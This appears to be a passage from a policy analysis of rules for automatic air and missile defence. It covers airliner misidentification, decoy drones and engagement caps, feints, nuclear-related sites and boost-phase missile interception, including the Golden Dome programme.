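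If the check caught nine out of ten mistakes in the example, it would cut four shootdowns to 0.4. If the equipment also failed unnoticed in one raid out of ten, the average would be 0.76, and more than half of those shootdowns would happen in the raids with broken equipment. Civil aircraft can't answer the encrypted challenge. They send open codes and broadcast their positions, but the broadcasts can fail. Flight 8243 lost its satellite navigation and its position broadcast before it crashed. A rule can let a friendly reply block automatic fire, but it should never allow automatic fire because an aircraft didn't reply.

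Protected corridors have a similar weakness. In 1988 air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, so being inside one was weak evidence that an aircraft was civilian. The corridor that Flight 655 used was 20 miles wide, yet the captain of the Vincennes thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre line. A narrow corridor, open only at listed times and programmed into the weapon, would leave less to a captain's impressions.

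Corridors are easiest to protect at cruising height, where few drones fly. The danger is greatest near runways, because airliners there are low and changing height, and airports are among the places air defences are most likely to guard. Flights 655 and 752 had just taken off, Flight 8243 was trying to land, and the aircraft Gettysburg targeted were approaching their carrier.

### Excluding crewed aircraft

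The obvious way to protect airliners is to exclude crewed aircraft from any automatic exemption, as the interception clause already does. But the system applies the clause based on its own classification of the target, so the exclusion fails if the system misclassifies an airliner as uncrewed.

| Aircraft | What the defenders took it for | Would the interception clause have exempted the shot? |
|---|---|---|
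| Iran Air 655, 1988 | F-14 fighter | No |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Yes |
| U.S. Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Yes |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Cruise missile | Yes |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Drone, by Russia's account | Yes |
| U.S. Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | Yes |

The exclusion would have required a person's approval only for Flight 655, and a person did approve that shot. To be effective, it has to depend on what the sensors measure, before anyone or anything gives the object a label. A second clause could read:

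> Automatic fire is exempt only if the object's measured flight is impossible for a crewed aircraft, or if controllers have closed the airspace and accounted for every aircraft in it. Otherwise, a person must approve the engagement after checking a source other than the weapon's own sensors.

Shells and most ballistic missiles would pass the first test easily. A slow drone would not, because a light aircraft can fly at the same speed, but a drone detected 40 kilometres away leaves 16 minutes for a check. Cruise missiles are harder because one detected at that distance arrives in 160 seconds, and an officer who needs 15 seconds per approval could approve only ten engagements in that time. If twenty arrived together while the airspace was still open, half could get through. This gives a government a strong reason to close its airspace early, but it also makes a surprise attack more dangerous.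 The clause would not have saved the F/A-18 that the Patriot system mistook for a ballistic missile unless the system had also checked its tracks against a second sensor.

The main objection is that attackers may imitate airliners. The chairman's review of the Vincennes case says that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in an air corridor if this confused its target, and could send a civil transponder code. An enemy can copy any flight profile that stops automatic fire. Hesitation has also caused deaths, as on the USS Stark.

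Defenders may still shoot at an excluded object, but they must check it first. An attacker that imitates an airliner convincingly gives them more time to check, because it has to fly higher, where radar can see it from farther away. A radar at ground level can see an object at height *h* metres from up to about 4.1√*h* kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it beyond that distance. A cruise missile flying at 50 metres appears at about 29 kilometres and, at 250 metres a second, arrives in just under two minutes. At 1,000 metres it appears at about 130 kilometres and takes almost nine minutes. That is long enough to call the pilot, ask civil controllers whether they expect a flight, or send a fighter that is already nearby. Imitation is more dangerous near an airport, where a missile can join the approach path at the last moment. A defender who keeps that airport open during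 a raid has to accept some of that risk.

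## Dealing with decoys and feints

A decoy is a cheap object that looks like a weapon and is meant to make the defence react, whereas an attacker that imitates an airliner wants the defence to hesitate. The attacker may use decoys to make the defence use up its interceptors or its cap before the real weapons arrive. It may also use them to find the defence, since a battery gives away its position when it switches on its radar or fires. Or it may want the defence to widen the war or kill bystanders by firing at the wrong thing or over the wrong place. A cap saves interceptors, but the enemy can use decoys to exhaust the cap itself. An exemption removes that weakness but lets the system fire off its interceptors at machine speed.

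### Israel's drones over the Bekaa Valley

On 9 June 1982 Israel attacked the air-defence batteries that Syria had moved into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) tells the story largely through David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force. As the Israeli strike force took off, Syria ordered its fighters to land. Ivry thought the Syrian commanders expected a "free-fire zone" where they could shoot at anything that flew. Israel sent drones in first, the batteries switched on their radars, and Israeli jets destroyed the batteries with missiles that home on radar signals.

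By the magazine's count, Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* gives 15 of 19 and says the details are still classified. MiGFlug's *Operation Mole Cricket 19*, a post on a commercial aviation site, says the Syrians reportedly fired 57 missiles at the drones and hit nothing. That is weak evidence, though 57 missiles, or about three per battery, is plausible.

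Ivry says that Israel already knew where every battery was, so it needed the drones mainly to make the radars transmit. Stricter orders about when to transmit might have saved the Syrians, but a cap on engagements would not have, because a battery had to switch on its radar before it could fire even once. By landing its fighters, Syria protected its pilots from its own missiles, but it also removed an obvious reason to check what the drones were.

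### Russia's decoys since 2024

Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* (November 2024) traces the decoy plan to late 2022. The best-known decoy is the Gerbera, a plywood and foam drone that imitates the Shahed. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that a Gerbera costs a tenth as much as a Shahed, according to Militarnyi's *Western components found in Russian Gerbera UAV*. Another Ukrainian estimate, in Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, is $2,000 to $3,000 for a Gerbera and $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed, a ratio of at least about 17 to 1.

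In November 2024 more than half of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine were decoys, according to two people the Associated Press interviewed. The share then seems to have fallen to 40 percent by October 2025, the figure Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat gave in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) found about the same share for the last quarter of 2025. For May 2026, the open-source researcher Clément Molin estimated 30 to 40 percent, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT*. The mix varies a lot between raids. Only about 300 of the 653 drones launched on the night of 5–6 December 2025 were attack drones, but in small, targeted attacks their share can reach 80 percent.

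These estimates may already be out of date. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports that 1,126 of the roughly 1,960 drones launched from 22 to 28 November were jet-powered Shaheds. Decoys and propeller-driven Shaheds made up the other 43 percent. If decoys were still 40 percent of that group, they were only about 17 percent of all the drones launched.

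Ukraine has had to treat nearly all incoming drones as real. Ihnat told the Associated Press that a drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude, so his forces jam or shoot at everything. A soldier who shoots drones down with portable missiles said he couldn't tell decoys from real drones by eye either, because the difference is inside.

Anokhin's figures for December 2025 suggest how much effort this takes. Russia launched 3,065 attack drones and 2,066 decoys, and 886 drones hit something. If all the hits were by attack drones, Ukraine stopped 2,179 attack drones and all 2,066 decoys. Nearly half of the drones it stopped would then be decoys, and it would have stopped 71 percent of the attack drones, compared with 83 percent of attack drones and decoys combined. Some of these drones were jammed or crashed, so the number of shots fired at decoys is unknown.

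Whether the decoys helped Russia is less clear. Anokhin found that hit rates fell to about 5 percent in some of the largest raids but reached 40 to 50 percent in some raids of 100 to 200 drones. Welsch concluded in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* that by early June 2026 saturation raids had been no more successful than smaller attacks. But some of the large raids flew deep into Ukraine, which gave the defenders more time. Anokhin also thinks the drones in these raids serve mainly to exhaust the defence so that more expensive missiles get through, an effect that drone hit rates would not measure.

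Decoys also help Russia find the defences. One type carries a camera that relays the position of air-defence units in the last moments before it falls. Perepechko's *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts* cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that Gerberas can detect those positions and record the hits of other drones. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a drone without a camera that carried a mobile-phone modem, apparently to transmit its location. Ukrainian analysts inferred that if the signal stopped early, Russian operators could assume there were defences there and send later drones around them. A cap does little to prevent this, because a single shot can reveal a battery.

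### What decoys do to a cap

Take a raid of 100 armed drones and 100 decoys that the defence cannot tell apart, and assume that every engagement succeeds. With a cap of 120, the defence engages 60 percent of the objects and so, on average, 60 of the armed drones. The other 40 get through unless an officer approves more engagements in time. Without a cap, the defence stops everything but spends 200 engagements, half of them on decoys. In general, with *R* armed drones, *D* decoys and a cap *C* smaller than their sum, the average number of armed drones left is

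*R* × (1 − *C*/(*R* + *D*))

If the sensors recognise half of the decoys and never mistake an armed drone for one, the defence ignores 50 objects and faces 150. A cap of 120 then covers 80 percent of them and leaves 20 armed drones. In the last two rows of the table, the sensors also mistake 10 of the armed drones for decoys, which is more realistic.

| What the sensors do | Cap | Engagements | Spent on decoys | Armed drones not engaged |
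|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart | 120 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Cannot tell them apart | None | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Recognise half the decoys | 120 | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| Recognise half the decoys | None | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Also mistake 10 armed drones for decoys | 120 | 120 | 43 | 23 |
| Also mistake 10 armed drones for decoys | None | 140 | 50 | 10 |

Imperfect sorting of decoys from armed drones helps a capped defence, which lets through 23 armed drones instead of 40. But it harms an uncapped defence with plenty of interceptors, which would otherwise have stopped every armed drone. A defence with engagements to spare can avoid most of that harm by engaging suspected decoys last instead of ignoring them.

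The order of arrival matters as much as the numbers. If the 100 decoys come first, they use up 100 of the 120 engagements, and 80 armed drones get through. A system with only 120 interceptors would fail in the same way as one capped at 120 engagements. A Russian soldier told Zvezda in October 2026 that Ukrainian forces at the front increasingly send empty drones first and then loaded ones.

A public cap is dangerous because an attacker who knows it can exceed it cheaply with decoys. Without decoys, all 100 armed drones would have fallen within the cap. Adding 100 decoys at $2,500 each costs $250,000 and gets 40 armed drones through. Getting 40 through with Shaheds alone would take 60 more Shaheds, at a cost of at least $3 million.

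The interception clause proposed earlier prevents decoys from using up the cap, because a decoy on course for a defended zone is an uncrewed aircraft in flight and so does not count towards it. Decoys can still deplete the supply of interceptors, so a commander may still want to ration them for reasons unrelated to escalation.

### Fixed triggers

A drafter might prefer a compromise in which the cap normally applies but an exemption replaces it during a large raid, for instance when the radar tracks 50 objects at once. The enemy can then choose which rule the defence follows. It can keep the cap in force by sending 49 armed drones, or trigger automatic fire by sending 50 decoys, at a cost of about $125,000, when airliners are landing or the defender's own jets are returning.

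A higher trigger number gives only limited protection. Welsch writes that up to 50 drones within 30 seconds are not uncommon in intense waves. That is more than forty times the average rate of the largest drone raids, and it would set off a trigger of 50 before an officer had properly looked at the screen. Basing the trigger on intelligence of a coming attack would not remove the problem, because such intelligence can also be faked. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls a first mission at a command post in Pokrovsk, which was to make a fake radio call because Russian forces were listening.

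The danger is smaller if reaching the threshold only permits automatic fire and an officer must still switch it on. The permission would lapse after perhaps ten minutes. If the decision takes 15 seconds, the defence loses that time once per raid rather than once per target. An enemy could still force a decision, but the officer would be the one making it. The drawback is that a battery that has lost contact with its officer would stay capped during a real attack.

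No public record shows an enemy exploiting a numerical cap or trigger, which is unsurprising because no government is known to have published one. The case against fixed triggers rests on how attackers have responded to other predictable defences.

### Provocation by feint

A feint is a movement that looks like the start of an attack. A government could send a drone towards a border and have it turn back at the last moment. If the defence fires, the government loses a cheap drone but gets a grievance or pictures of wreckage in a village. A feint with a crewed aircraft is more dangerous, but the interception clause already requires a person to decide whether to fire on one. States seem to retaliate less when a drone is shot down than when a crew is, so the more serious risk from a drone feint is harm to bystanders.

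An attacker can increase that risk through its choice of route. According to Welsch, Russian attacks flew more often along Moldovan and Romanian airspace in 2025, and the Associated Press reports that three decoys of Russian origin crashed in Moldova within a week in November 2024. Russia may have found that Ukraine could shoot less freely near those borders, and jammed drones go astray, so neither fact shows that Russia intended to provoke. The Iranian pilots' claim to have caused the Kuwait shootdown is no firmer evidence of intent.

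Provocation is the least documented of the enemy's aims, and a careful drafter would already have included most of the safeguards against it, such as limits on where wreckage may land and a check that every airliner is accounted for. These conditions need to stay in force during a saturation attack, because if a large raid suspended them, an enemy could remove them by launching a few dozen foam drones.

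### Remedies and what they cost

Better sensors would help with all of these problems, but the attacker can respond cheaply. Russia has attached silver-painted foam balls to some drones so that they look larger on radar. According to CSIS, it also fitted fake missiles to armed drones within four months of fitting the first real one. Speed is harder to fake, because a foam drone with a propeller cannot keep up with a jet. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counts about 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others that got past Ukraine's defences in the last full week of November 2026. Giving fast objects priority would therefore direct scarce interceptors at the drones most likely to be armed and to get through. However, slow armed drones would be engaged later, and Russia could start building jet decoys.

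Sorting by predicted impact point suits rockets and shells, whose paths a radar can calculate. The defence doesn't have to know whether a rocket is a dummy if it will land in an empty field. But predictions are sometimes wrong. If a defence ignores 40 rockets in each raid and 2 percent of them hit a protected area after all, that is an average of nearly one hit per raid. The method is little help against drones, which can turn at any time before the final dive.

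A defence that sends cheap interceptor drones first does not need to sort decoys from real weapons. This also saves missiles, lets the main batteries keep their radars off and, where pilots choose the targets, does not count towards the cap. But it only works if there is enough time. A slow drone detected 40 kilometres away leaves time for three five-minute chases before the defence needs a missile. A jet drone at 500 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than five minutes, too little for even one full chase.

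Russia has exploited the limited speed of interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones gained the upper hand in the spring, and that Russia then raised its launches of jet drones from around 350 in June to 1,500 in July. Frontliner wrote that summer that interceptor drones could not catch the newest jets, although Anokhin had mentioned reports of successes against earlier ones. Ukraine is developing faster interceptors, but for now a defence that relies on cheap interceptors needs missiles in reserve.

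Ignoring objects that seem harmless saves the most ammunition but carries the greatest risk, because many decoys are no longer harmless. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia's Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Gerbera now carries a 10-kilogram warhead and a bag of incendiary mixture. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new decoy drone is all Chinese parts* describes another type that can carry 15 kilograms, and UNITED24 Media reports that a Gerbera that came down in February 2026 had mounts for small attack drones. If a defence ignored 50 decoys and one in five carried 10 kilograms of explosive, it would let through 100 kilograms, as much as two ordinary Shaheds carry. That may be acceptable over farmland, but not near a fuel depot. Some Russian drones also circle to relay control signals to others, so an object can matter even if it isn't attacking anything. A rule could allow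 a defence to ignore an object only while the object cannot reach any listed asset, and require the system to keep tracking it.

Keeping a threshold secret protects it for a while. An attacker that knows only that the threshold lies between 1 and 128 tracks can find it in seven raids by halving the range each time, if it can tell whether the defence went automatic. Changing the threshold at irregular intervals disrupts this search. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, finds that Russia adjusts the size and mix of its waves and then keeps each pattern for three to six months, so a defence that changed its thresholds every week would be much harder to study.

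With this unpredictability, crews would have to check the current number instead of learning one by heart. On nights with a low number, automatic fire would also start earlier and put more aircraft at risk. Other governments can't verify a secret number. If a state published only the range, they could check only whether the number had stayed within it, and only from logs released after the raid.

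## Handling nuclear-related sites and strategic missiles

A defence that wastes its fire on decoys may lose a fuel depot, but if it loses a radar used to detect nuclear missiles, the government that owned the radar may fear that a nuclear strike is about to follow. Nuclear entanglement is the sharing of sites, sensors, missiles or command links between nuclear and conventional forces. It makes a cap difficult to write, because a cap limits how often a machine fires, and near nuclear forces a single engagement, or a single weapon that gets through the defence, may be enough to start a crisis.

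The Carnegie Endowment, which had Russian and Chinese teams study the problem, also counts conventional threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems as entanglement. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes two ways such threats could lead to nuclear war. One is "misinterpreted warning", when an attack meant to win a conventional battle looks to the victim like preparation for a nuclear one. The other involves the "damage-limitation window", the period in which a state still has the sensors it would need to limit the harm of a nuclear war. A state losing those sensors may feel pressure to act before the window closes.

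Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* gives Acton's example. U.S. early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also alert regional defences to conventional missiles. Russia might attack the satellites solely to help its conventional missiles get past the defences in Europe, but Washington could conclude that Russia was preparing for nuclear war.

### Defending a site that nuclear forces depend on

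On the night of 22–23 May 2024, drones hit the Armavir station in southern Russia, part of the country's network for detecting nuclear missiles. A satellite image in The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* (2024) shows significant damage to one of the station's two radars. An attack on a radar at Orsk four days later apparently failed. An unnamed U.S. official quoted by the Arms Control Association said damage to such radars could hurt stability between Russia and the United States.

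The military case for these attacks was thin. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that Ukraine's ATACMS ballistic missiles had little trouble getting through Russian defences while the Armavir radar was working, and that Orsk is too far from Ukraine to support Russian operations there. The attacks weakened Russia's warning of a nuclear attack, whatever Ukraine intended. Russia's published policy at the time allowed nuclear use in response to an attack on critical sites that would undermine its ability to retaliate, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* argues that the world may have come closer to a nuclear accident, but there is no public evidence that Russian leaders thought a nuclear strike was coming. Russia had other radars and was fighting Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Russia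 would have found the same loss much harder to dismiss in a direct crisis with the United States.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian bomber bases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby. Ukraine had a military reason to attack, because the bombers had been launching conventional cruise missiles at its cities, but the same types of bomber also carry Russia's air-launched nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while U.S. officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones.

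Drones launched from trucks give a defender very little warning. Suppose 30 small drones take off 5 kilometres from a base and fly at 25 metres a second, so that they arrive in 200 seconds. A gun that needs 5 seconds for each drone can stop them all in 150 seconds, so if an officer takes longer than 50 seconds to permit firing, some will get through. This makes a strong case for automatic defence, because each drone it stops means one less loss from which a frightened government has to judge what the attacker intended.

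Mistakes are also more serious at these sites. A battery at a bomber base may shoot down one of the bombers it is protecting. Less obviously, commanders may treat the battery's own fire as evidence of an attack. If a gun at an early-warning radar opens fire on a flock of birds, and the radar loses power for an unrelated reason a minute later, nuclear commanders receive two reports that seem to confirm each other. The rule should therefore let the gun fire but prevent reports of its firing from raising the alert level of nuclear forces until a person has checked what it fired at.

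Civilian aircraft are easier to protect near a remote radar than near an airport, because a government can permanently close a small circle of airspace around the radar with little effect on airlines. Listing the radar as a protected asset reveals little, since an early-warning radar is the size of a large building and visible to commercial satellites.

A cap on outward force does almost nothing to protect the other side's nuclear sites. A radar-hunting drone allowed ten engagements can destroy an early-warning radar in its first. The Red Cross's proposed limit on targets would permit that too. A drafter should require a person to approve any attack on a listed early-warning radar, missile silo, bomber base or nuclear command post, even if the weapon has engagements left under the cap. An enemy might shelter conventional aircraft at a listed bomber base, but the rule would only delay an attack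 there until a person had considered it.

### Missiles that could carry nuclear warheads

A radar can measure a missile's path and speed and estimate its size, but it can't detect whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. Knowing the type of missile helps only a little, because many types can carry either kind. Klare gives the example of China's DF-17, whose gliding warhead may be nuclear or conventional, and warns that a state might mistake an early conventional strike with such weapons for the start of a nuclear one.

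Ukraine has faced this ambiguity for years. Russia's Iskander and Kinzhal missiles can both carry nuclear warheads, and Russia has fired many of them with conventional ones. In November 2022 Britain's defence ministry judged that Russia was also firing old cruise missiles designed only for nuclear use, probably with the warheads removed, to distract the defenders. Software that inferred a nuclear attack from the type of missile would have raised a false alarm. When Russia first fired its intermediate-range Oreshnik at the city of Dnipro in November 2024, it told the United States shortly beforehand through a channel for reducing nuclear risks, which gave Washington information that Ukrainian radar could not have provided.

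Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons of its own, faced the same question during its fighting with India in May 2025. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in making India look reckless, and India is not known to put nuclear warheads on the BrahMos. But the time is plausible, because the missile flies at close to 1,000 metres a second, and a ground radar would detect one flying at a height of 50 metres only about 29 seconds before it arrived. The two governments agreed a ceasefire on 10 May.

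Pakistan did not need to know what warhead the missile carried before trying to shoot it down. Intercepting it would have saved the people at the base if it was conventional, and many more if it was nuclear. The type of warhead matters only for what a government does next. In an earlier accident, in March 2022, India fired a BrahMos into Pakistan by mistake, and the missile flew over Pakistani territory for almost four minutes before it crashed. Pakistan tracked it but did not shoot it down or retaliate. Intercepting it would have done little harm, but deciding that it was the first of many could have started a war.

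Interception carries some risk. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) notes that a collision could make a nuclear warhead explode, either because its makers did not build it to stay safe on impact or because they designed it to go off when struck. Wreckage could also scatter radioactive material. But these risks are poor reasons to let the missile reach a city.

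The warhead might also affect which missile a defence engages first. Suppose a nuclear explosion would kill 100,000 people and a conventional one would kill five. If one in 100,000 nuclear-capable missiles carries a nuclear warhead, this adds only one expected death per missile to the conventional five, so it hardly affects the order. If a crisis raises the chance to one in 1,000, it adds 100, and those missiles should come first. The software cannot work out that probability from radar tracks, but a commander with intelligence about warheads leaving storage might make a reasonable guess.

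Launches have been misread before. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin before it became clear that the rocket was no threat. The Hill's *Early warning systems warned North Korea missile could hit US* describes a smaller case from January 2022, when early U.S. readings suggested that a North Korean missile could reach the Aleutian Islands or California. It landed in the sea between Japan and China. People were able to correct both errors because they had minutes to do so and the first readings did not automatically trigger anything irreversible. A short-range battery that fired at either rocket would have wasted an interceptor. A system able to destroy a long-range missile soon after launch would be in a much worse position, because it has to act on those first readings.

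### The first minutes of a long-range missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Its engines burn for three to five minutes in the boost phase, and faster-burning designs are possible. On a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, the warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase. It then falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

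The boost phase is a good time to intercept a missile because the exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released warheads or decoys, but the defender has very little time to act. The American Physical Society worked out a timeline, in seconds after launch, for two North Korean missiles, one with liquid fuel and one with faster-burning solid fuel.

| Event | Hwasong-15, liquid fuel | Hwasong-18, solid fuel |
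|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
| The system knows enough about the path to fire | 65 | 45 |
| Latest intercept that protects the whole continental United States | 260 | 145 |
| Time left for the interceptor to fly | 195 | 100 |

These times assume that the system fires at the earliest useful moment, "almost automatically", with nobody pausing to decide. An interceptor that flew at 5 kilometres a second from the start would lose 150 kilometres of reach for every 30 seconds of delay. With realistic acceleration, the society puts the loss at 120 kilometres against the Hwasong-15 and 135 against the Hwasong-18. For a launch from north-central North Korea, losing those 135 kilometres eliminates every safe position at sea from which an interceptor fired by a ship, drone or aircraft could reach the Hwasong-18 in time.

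Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of finding a safe position, but satellites keep moving, so the defender needs a great many to have one in the right place. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many. Let *v* be the interceptor's speed, *T* the time after launch by which it must hit the missile, and *r* the "release time", which covers detecting the launch, assessing it, deciding and sending the order. The interceptor can reach targets up to

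*v*(*T* − *r*)

away. The area it covers grows with the square of that distance, so for launches from a small area the number of satellites needed is roughly proportional to

1/[*v*(*T* − *r*)]²

If an officer needs 15 seconds to decide, the release time *r* rises from 30 seconds to 45. When *T* is 100 seconds, this reduces the interceptor's flying time from 70 seconds to 55 and increases the number of satellites needed by about 62 percent. The table uses Lair and colleagues' figures for interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second, the speed they consider most feasible.

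| Missiles to stop | *T* | Satellites without the 15 seconds | Satellites with them | Added initial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles | 100 seconds | 5,646 | 9,141 | $15 billion |
| 110 Chinese missiles in silos | 190 seconds | 27,319 | 33,007 | $24 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles | 345 seconds | 2,646 | 2,906 | $1 billion |

The costs are probably far too low, because they assume interceptors at $1.3 million each, the bottom of the range. The defender would also have to replace about a fifth of the satellites every year. The North Korean row is for a missile faster than any the country is known to have. The Sarmat row looks cheap because it allows interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time many of the warheads may already have separated. Even so, the table shows why designers will want to leave people out of the decision,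 since allowing 15 seconds for deliberation against a fast missile would require thousands more satellites.

Lair and colleagues also model a release time of 15 seconds, which they think the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used in its cost estimate. This would leave "functionally no decision time", and the system might fire at peaceful space launches or research rockets. If it monitored 300 space launches a year for ten years and wrongly engaged one in 1,000, it would attack three. China launches its astronauts from Jiuquan, in the same part of the country as one of its silo fields, so one of the three could have a crew.

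### Defensive fire over someone else's country

Intercepting a missile soon after launch is clearly defensive, since the missile is already on its way. The interception has to happen while the missile's engines are burning, when it is still near the launch site. North Korean missiles heading for the United States would often be hundreds of kilometres inside China by the time an interceptor reached them. The defender might fire dozens of interceptors over Chinese territory, and the American Physical Society expects their last stages, and any interceptors that missed, to come down in China or Russia.

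A hit can also leave the warhead intact. The warhead would then fall short of its target and might explode in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States. The society calls the timing needed to prevent this a formidable problem that may have no solution, though it adds that the warhead would probably fall on thinly populated land during a nuclear war already under way.

The interception clause proposed earlier fits these engagements badly. It exempts force against a missile "on course to enter" a defended zone, but nobody can be sure where a missile is going while its engines burn, because it can still turn and its range depends on when the engines stop. After they stop, the warhead follows a path that a computer can predict. A drafter can use the engine cutoff as a dividing line, since "on course" has a definite meaning only from that point.

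Interceptors can cause trouble with a third power even when they hit the warhead much later. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, meant to hit North Korean warheads in space. Defense One reported in 2017 that the most likely intercept route would send them "into the teeth of the Russian early warning net", and possibly over Russia itself. The U.S. general responsible said her command was aware of the problem and working on it. The Daily Beast's *How a North Korean Missile Could Accidentally Trigger a U.S.-Russia Nuclear War* asked whether poor Russian radars and satellites could turn such an intercept into an accidental war.

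Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told The National Interest that he saw no reason to expect a problem with identifying the threat. He is probably right about a single North Korean missile, because four interceptors do not look like an attempt to destroy Russia's nuclear forces. But at four interceptors per missile, the United States would fire 40 at a salvo of ten, nearly its whole stock, and Russian radar crews would find that harder to explain. A midcourse intercept leaves the United States several minutes to tell Moscow what it is firing and why, so it would not be sensible to skip the call to save 15 seconds.

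### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the national missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The order covered missiles from major powers as well as smaller adversaries and called for space-based interceptors that can hit missiles in the boost phase. The plan has since narrowed, at least for its first stage. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it was giving priority to a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" (decapitation means a surprise attack on the country's leaders), according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, links existing defences. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology, including directed energy.

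The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Larger production contracts would follow only if the programme judged the idea feasible. Guetlein estimates that his programme will cost $185 billion over ten years, while the CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fulfils the whole order. The Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from a smaller design.

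Funding is also uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a one-off spending bill that Congress now seems unlikely to pass, and that Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead. The programme's deputy director said that its command-and-control system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details and has not explained publicly how much of the decision to fire would be left to software. No boost-phase interceptor is in orbit yet, so the government can still decide this before the system's design determines it by default.

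### Missile defence and a rival's ability to retaliate

Interceptors hurt nobody on the ground when they work, so it may seem strange that rivals object to them. The objection has five steps.

1. Nuclear rivals deter each other because each could retaliate after suffering a first strike.
2. A well-planned first strike could destroy most of the victim's missiles before they left the ground.
3. A defence that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived.
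4. A state with both a strong first-strike force and such a defence would be more tempted to attack, or would look as if it were.
5. The rival therefore builds more weapons, or plans to launch them earlier in a crisis.

Suppose a rival has 300 missiles with one warhead each, and the defender has 60 interceptors, fires two at each missile and stops 80 percent of those it engages. If the rival launches everything, the defence engages 30 missiles and stops 24, so 276 get through. If the defender has already destroyed 270 missiles in a first strike, the same defence can engage all 30 that remain, and only six get through. The defence could therefore be very useful to a state that strikes first, even though it would do little against a full attack.

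The fourth step is the weakest, because six warheads could still kill millions of people, and a sane leader would hardly accept that for the sake of a first strike. The temptation to strike depends on overconfidence in the defence. After Trump suggested that U.S. interceptors were about 97 percent effective, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) worried that a president who believed this might think he could strike North Korea and keep U.S. cities safe. The American Physical Society finds that no existing system has been shown to be effective against realistic ICBM threats. It adds that a defence against nuclear missiles must be nearly perfect to protect decisively, but starts to affect rivals at once.

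Some evidence supports the fifth step. The society expected U.S. interceptors to outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive a first strike, once the Navy had fitted its ships with a newer type of interceptor. China may have been building several hundred silos partly to make such a strike harder. But China could also want more missiles for prestige, or because it fears U.S. offensive weapons, and we can't tell from the silos alone which reason mattered most.

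Defenders of the programme have usually replied that the numbers are small. U.S. policy in 2022 was that the ground-based system was "neither intended nor capable" of defeating Russian or Chinese missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*. That is convincing for 44 interceptors but less so for Golden Dome, whose founding order names major powers as adversaries. Congress had already removed the word "limited" from the law on missile defence in 2016. An engagement cap could in theory make the promise more credible. A constellation limited by software to 20 engagements would suit defence against North Korea but be of little use against Russia. But Moscow couldn't inspect the software, and Washington could change the number in minutes, so rivals will count satellites instead.

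Another reply is that Russia and China can defeat the defence anyway, so their ability to retaliate is safe. Defense One (2026) estimates that stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack would take hundreds of thousands of satellites, even if the missiles burned for three minutes, and faster-burning missiles would raise that number. Lair and colleagues cite an old estimate that a missile only 5 percent heavier could burn out in 100 seconds, and another that giving up less than a fifth of the payload could cut the burn to 60 seconds. If the defence took 45 seconds to release an interceptor against a 60-second missile, the interceptor would have 15 seconds left, enough to travel 60 kilometres. Rivals could also shoot at the satellites, blind them with lasers or put nuclear weapons in orbit.

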